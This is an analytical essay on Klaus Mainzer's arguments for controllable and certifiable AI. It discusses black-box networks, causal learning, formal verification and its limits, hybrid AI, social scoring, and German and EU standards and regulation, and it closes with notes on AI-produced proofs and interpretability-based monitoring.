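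The more likely benefit of neuromorphic hardware is lower energy use, which is also the main argument TUM gives for it. But energy is one of the limits on a superintelligence, so if the technology Mainzer recommends works, it will make a superintelligence cheaper to run and easier to hide.

### AI's mathematical results of 2026

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a limit on computation that computer scientists had assumed. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support.

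P versus NP remains open, as The New York Times (2026) explains in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n, but this alone does not make the algorithm polynomial. An algorithm that took 2 to the power of √n steps, for example, would refute the hypothesis, but its running time would still grow faster than n², n³ and every other fixed power of n.

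None of this affects the halting problem or any other proved limit, so Mainzer's claim about proved foundations still holds. But it is a reason not to treat the conjectures of complexity theory as equally secure. If P equaled NP, and an algorithm could solve NP problems quickly in practice, many of the problems that seem to hold a superintelligence back would become easy.

The results do more to weaken Mainzer's appeals to human mathematical ability. In the preface, he stresses that human intelligence proved the foundations. He also told Lenzen that people should not be too modest about their judgement, citing the precise insights they had gained into mathematics long before computers. In the 2025 essay, he writes that ChatGPT cannot do even the simplest mathematics and that logical thinking is alien to it.

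The historical point is still true, but it is no longer much of a reason for confidence. Anthropic (October 2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published its own refutation of the hypothesis, for which a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In December, Anthropic posted a paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

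Mainzer's core argument does not depend on people leading in mathematics, because a theorem limits machines whether a person or a machine proved it. But he wants people to keep control of machines by knowing their foundations, so people must understand the theorems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems but say that the real goal is understanding. If machines produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, people could know less and less about the foundations of the systems they are supposed to control.

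## Mainzer's case for controllable and certifiable AI

Mainzer thinks people can keep control of AI if they decide what a system is for before building it and then prove that the program does what they intended. He argued for the first step, which he called technology design, in 2016. Proof became prominent only in the second edition, which added a chapter on safety.

### Purpose before development

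Rust and Mainzer (2020), in *Die Zukunft der Medizin*, report on a May 2019 debate in Munich about AI in medicine. Their report includes a lecture by Mainzer that covers in a few pages many themes from the second edition's closing chapters.

Mainzer contrasts technology design with technology assessment, which lets developers get on with their work and judges the consequences at the end, when he says it may be too late. He accepts that nobody can plan innovation, but he thinks a society can set incentives for the results it wants, so that ethics encourages useful inventions instead of slowing all of them down. His model is Germany's social market economy, where the state sets a framework and companies compete within it. The standard is the dignity of the individual, which the German constitution puts first.

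Mainzer needs this standard because "service" leaves open whom the AI should serve. The watch in the book's opening story shows a businessman his own blood pressure. If it also sent the readings to his health insurer, it would still be providing a service, but to the insurer as well. Dignity gives him some protection, but it doesn't fully settle the case, since he might agree to share the data for a lower premium.

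### Neural networks as black boxes

Chapter 11 is called "How safe is artificial intelligence?", and half of its 22 pages are about neural networks as black boxes. Even a small network shows the difficulty. Suppose it reads handwritten digits from images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, has 100 hidden units in the middle, and ends in ten outputs, one for each digit. Each hidden unit multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum on if it is positive. The outputs then combine the values of the hidden units in a similar way. Training has to set

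784 × 100 + 100 + 100 × 10 + 10 = 79,510 numbers.

Anyone can print out these numbers and repeat the calculation by hand. But a single weight only gives the influence of one pixel on one hidden unit, and the effect of that unit depends on all the other pixels and on ten more weights. Shuffling the hidden units together with their weights also gives a very different-looking list that produces exactly the same answers. Mainzer's example in the lecture is Google Brain, which had a billion connections, over 12,000 times as many as this network.

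In his 2025 essay, Mainzer says that statistical physics can describe the overall behaviour of such a network, but that it has too many parameters for anyone to locate the cause of a single output. In 2020 he also warned that networks are often sensitive to small changes in their inputs. This sensitivity is probably the more serious problem for safety. An engineer doesn't need to follow every atom in a steel beam, because a slightly heavier load bends the beam only slightly more, whereas altering a few pixels can change a neural network's answer.

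### Incomplete information and human institutions

Mainzer spends the next three pages of the chapter on decisions under incomplete information. His example in 2020 was poker, where Libratus looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, both players are in equilibrium when they choose each move at random a third of the time. Provably, no opponent can beat this strategy on average.

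A rock-paper-scissors player who follows the strategy will still lose many rounds, so a bad outcome does not prove the strategy wrong. The same is true of a car that slows down a little beside a parked van when it cannot detect whether a child is behind it. Its makers have to justify the rule it followed, not the result in a single case. But the proof for rock-paper-scissors depends on fixed rules and a short list of moves, which road traffic lacks.

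Mainzer ends chapter 11 with a section on how safe human institutions are. The accidents he cites in the 2019 lecture show why this question belongs there, since readable software is not enough if the people responsible for it check the wrong things. They were the overdoses a radiation machine gave patients between 1985 and 1987, the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, and the Boeing 737 Max crashes. None involved a neural network, and engineers could read all the code. Ariane 5 failed because its makers had reused software from Ariane 4, and the faster rocket produced a number too large for the space the program allowed. On the 737 Max, software pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor, roughly as Boeing had designed it to, and the American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing.

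### Correlation and cause

Mainzer's first remedy is causal learning. He says in the lecture that most machine learning is statistics, and that a correlation between a substance and shrinking tumours does not guarantee a working drug. In an invented example with 1,000 patients, the substance does nothing, but it correlates with shrinking tumours because doctors give it mostly to patients at an early stage of the disease, whose tumours often shrink anyway.

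| Stage | Treated | Of these, tumour shrank | Untreated | Of these, tumour shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 400 | 320 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Late | 100 | 20 (20%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 340 (68%) | 500 | 160 (32%) |

If the data leave out the stage, the substance seems to double a patient's chances. A program could use this correlation to predict quite well whose tumour will shrink. But if doctors gave the substance to everyone, 500 tumours would shrink, the same number as if they gave it to nobody. More data of this kind wouldn't help, because a million patients with the same proportions would give the same misleading percentages. Doctors have to record the stage or assign the treatment at random.

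Mainzer defines causal learning as deriving a model of causes and effects from observations, interventions and assumptions about the laws of the field. He traces the dispute back to David Hume, for whom causation was a habit of associating impressions, and Immanuel Kant, who held that people propose causal laws and then test them. The search for the Higgs particle is his best example of combining theory with statistics. Physicists predicted from theory how the particle would decay, then used machine learning to look for that pattern in billions of collisions. Mainzer overstates the role of machine learning when he credits it with the definitive discovery, which he says CERN announced in August 2018. CERN had announced the discovery in 2012, and the 2018 result concerned one particular kind of decay.

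Causal learning wouldn't necessarily make a neural network's workings understandable. Mainzer tends to treat finding the causes of a tumour and finding the causes of a network's output as one problem, but a network could learn the right causes of cancer without anyone being able to tell how it reaches its outputs. In one respect the network is easier to study than the tumour, because a researcher can change a single pixel and run it again as often as necessary.

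### Responsibility for harm

In the preface to the second edition, Mainzer says machine learning needs more explanation and a clearer attribution of causes and effects, so that people can decide questions of responsibility in driving and medicine. In the lecture, he goes further and says nobody can settle these questions while causes and effects remain unclear.

This claim is too strong when applied to compensation. In Germany, the keeper of a car is generally liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was at fault, so a victim doesn't need to know what happened inside the network. Since 2017, German law has also required automated cars to record when control passes between the driver and the system. That record can help a court decide who was in charge, even though it doesn't explain the network.

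Mainzer's argument is stronger on blame and prevention. If a diagnostic program misses a cancer, the hospital needs to know whether the image was poor, the training data included too few similar patients, or the doctor should have noticed the mistake. Otherwise it can't prevent the same error. People are not fully transparent either. In *Grenzen der KI – theoretisch, praktisch, ethisch* (2022), Mainzer and the logician Reinhard Kahle write that experienced drivers and doctors react intuitively, without being aware of each logical step. But a doctor can at least answer questions and justify a decision by the standards of the profession.

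### Testing and proof

Mainzer's other remedy is verification. In the lecture that Rust and Mainzer published, he calls a program correct, or *certified*, if someone can verify that it meets a given specification. This is stricter than ordinary usage, in which an inspector may certify a product after testing it. He admits that many users settle for sample tests to save time and money, but says these are not enough where safety is critical.

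A program with 64 yes-or-no inputs has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible cases. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 585 years. A proof can cover them all in a few lines. Suppose a program should return the larger of two 32-bit numbers, *a* and *b*. It returns *a* if *a* ≥ *b*, and otherwise *b*. Its specification requires the result to be at least as large as both numbers and equal to one of them.

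1. If *a* ≥ *b*, the program returns *a*, which is at least as large as both and equal to one of them.
2. Otherwise *b* is larger, the program returns *b*, and the same holds.

There is no third case, so the program is correct for every input. But if the specification had lacked the words "and equal to one of them", a program that always returned the largest possible 32-bit number would also pass.

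For longer programs, people use proof assistants, software that checks every step of a proof. Mainzer likes to work with Coq, a French proof assistant since renamed Rocq. He traces the idea to early twentieth-century logicians, who turned mathematical theories into formal systems to prove things about them. He wants to combine proof assistants with causal learning and certify AI programs "before letting them loose on humanity", though he concedes that practitioners may find this laborious.

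Testing is better than Mainzer suggests for comparing a machine with people. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If driverless cars covered 300 million miles without a fatal accident, their makers could say with about 95 per cent confidence that the cars were no worse than human drivers. No proof could establish this, because the accident rate depends on real roads. But a major software update would cast doubt on the evidence, and collecting it means exposing people to an unproven system.

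### The limits of verification

In the early 1950s the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. One such property is never ordering an overdose. A checker that could detect this property in every program would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For any harmless program P, somebody could write a new program that runs P and then orders an overdose. The new program would be safe only if P never finished, so the checker's verdict on it would show whether P finishes.

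This damages Mainzer's case less than it seems to, because a certifier doesn't have to reach a verdict on every program. It can refuse to certify any program that comes without a proof. Developers would then have a reason to write programs that are easy to verify, which is the kind of incentive Mainzer has in mind for technology design.

Rice's theorem also doesn't apply to the digit-reading network, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps. The network is hard to check because each of its 100 hidden units either passes on a value or doesn't, which gives up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. Within one pattern, the network is a simple linear formula and easy to check. Mainzer wrote in 2020 that the general problem is NP-complete and therefore practically infeasible, though people can still prove the safety of some classes of networks. "Infeasible" is too pessimistic, because NP-completeness only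 concerns the worst case. Mainzer and Kahle point out that SAT-solving, which tackles another NP-complete problem, now has far-reaching applications.

The lack of a specification is a much harder problem. To prove that the network recognises every handwritten 3, somebody would need an exact definition of a 3 in terms of pixels, and with that definition they would have little need for the network. "Drives safely" is even harder to specify. A car that never moves would satisfy a rule against running people over, so the specification must also set how much risk is acceptable for the sake of getting somewhere. Nobody has even the beginnings of a formula for "serves people", so a proof assistant could never check Mainzer's ethical standard, and people would have to judge it by other means.

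### Partial guarantees and hybrid AI

Engineers can still prove useful things about parts of a system. Suppose a neural network drives the car, and a small conventional program watches the distance to the next obstacle. At 30 metres per second, with half a second's delay and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs

30 × 0.5 + 30² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 71 metres to stop.

Engineers could prove that the program orders full braking whenever the measured distance to a stationary obstacle falls below this value, regardless of the network's output. They could not prove that the sensors detect every obstacle, a task often given to another neural network. For that network they can prove narrower claims, for instance that changing the pixels of a given image by up to 1 per cent each never alters its answer. Such a proof covers only images that close to the given one.

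In *Why Safety Matters*, the German research organisation Fraunhofer argues that safe AI has less to do with AI than with safety engineering. The braking program supports this view, since it makes the car safer without making the network easier to understand. Mainzer puts more weight on research into the foundations of learning. Such research would help with the obstacle detector, which the braking program relies on.

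In their 2022 book, Mainzer and Kahle defend a broader combination, which they call hybrid AI. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules. One of their examples is a PROLOG flight database, which includes the rule that a city is reachable if there is a direct flight to it, or to another city from which it is reachable. The program can then infer that a traveller can get from Lisbon to Stuttgart via Frankfurt, and anyone can follow the reasoning. But it proved practically impossible to capture all of a natural language, or an expert's intuition, in explicit rules. Statistical learning handles both better, but its results come without an explanation. A hybrid system might use a neural network to interpret the traveller's question and the database to answer it, which would prevent made-up flights.

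The idea was not theirs alone. Huber (2020), in *Lernen aus der Black Box*, also proposes combining neural networks with knowledge processing.

The strongest support for hybrid AI has since come from mathematics. In October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a conventional proof checker confirmed the argument. Nobody had to understand the network, because the checker would have rejected a faulty proof wherever it came from. This approach works well for outputs that a machine can check completely, including many computer programs, but it helps much less with a medical diagnosis or a turn at a busy junction.

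### China's social score and Europe's values

Verification can guarantee that a program follows its specification, even if the specification is bad. A program that takes fifty points off a citizen's score for every critical remark about the government could be formally verified. So Mainzer also needs an argument about what AI should be used for, and he turns to politics in chapter 12, with sections on China's "social score" and the New Silk Road and on the global contest of value systems.

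In the lecture, Mainzer describes three competitors: Silicon Valley, China and Europe. Silicon Valley companies ultimately want a successful business model, even when they build networks in poorer countries. China pursues state monopoly through the New Silk Road, its programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad. China's social score requires complete data on all citizens and a central rating of them, which is one reason the country wants the fastest supercomputers. It values collective harmony and the security of the state most, a priority Mainzer considers close to the Confucian tradition. He contrasts both competitors with Europe and its commitment to human rights, which he traces to the French Revolution and to older philosophical and religious ideas.

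This account of China is too simple. The social credit system consisted mostly of blacklists and local trials, much of it aimed at companies, and it never gave every citizen a single national score. The contrast also makes Europe look more united than it is, and European governments use surveillance technology too. But Mainzer is right that the purpose of such systems has to be a political choice. The EU's AI Act has banned certain kinds of social scoring since February 2025, which is technology design in roughly his sense.

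Mainzer writes in the 2018 preface that AI will decide the contest between social systems. If so, a country that meets his demand for proof by certifying its programs thoroughly may fall behind in that contest to one that doesn't. Mainzer hopes that ethics will steer innovation instead of holding it back, but incentives in Europe have little influence on developers elsewhere.

### Standards, audits and explanations in practice

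Mainzer has also worked on certification outside his books. DIN's *Setting the course for the AI Roadmap* (2019) lists him among the 18 members of a steering group that DIN founded with the economics ministry and others on 1 August 2019. Wolfgang Wahlster of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence chaired it. According to DIN, the group coordinated the work of some 300 experts. DIN's *Normungsroadmap Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021) records that the first roadmap came out in November 2020. It contained 83 needs for action, and DIN counts 11 of them as matters for lawmakers.

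Later projects on DIN's list include specifications for explainability, for measuring uncertainty in machine learning and for AI testing tools. These are close to Mainzer's concerns, but so many people were involved that they are weak evidence of his influence. The European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC describe the roadmap's second edition as the basis for a globally recognised seal of approval for trustworthy technology.

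The law is moving more slowly. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). An audit can show whether a company tests its models properly and keeps its promises, but that is far from proving that a model meets a specification.

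Explaining neural networks has also turned out to be harder than Mainzer's programme assumes. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, so the company's interpretability team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Mainzer said in 2019 that statistical testing was not enough for safety-critical systems. By that standard, today's large models should not make life-or-death decisions unless a simpler, provable system can overrule them.
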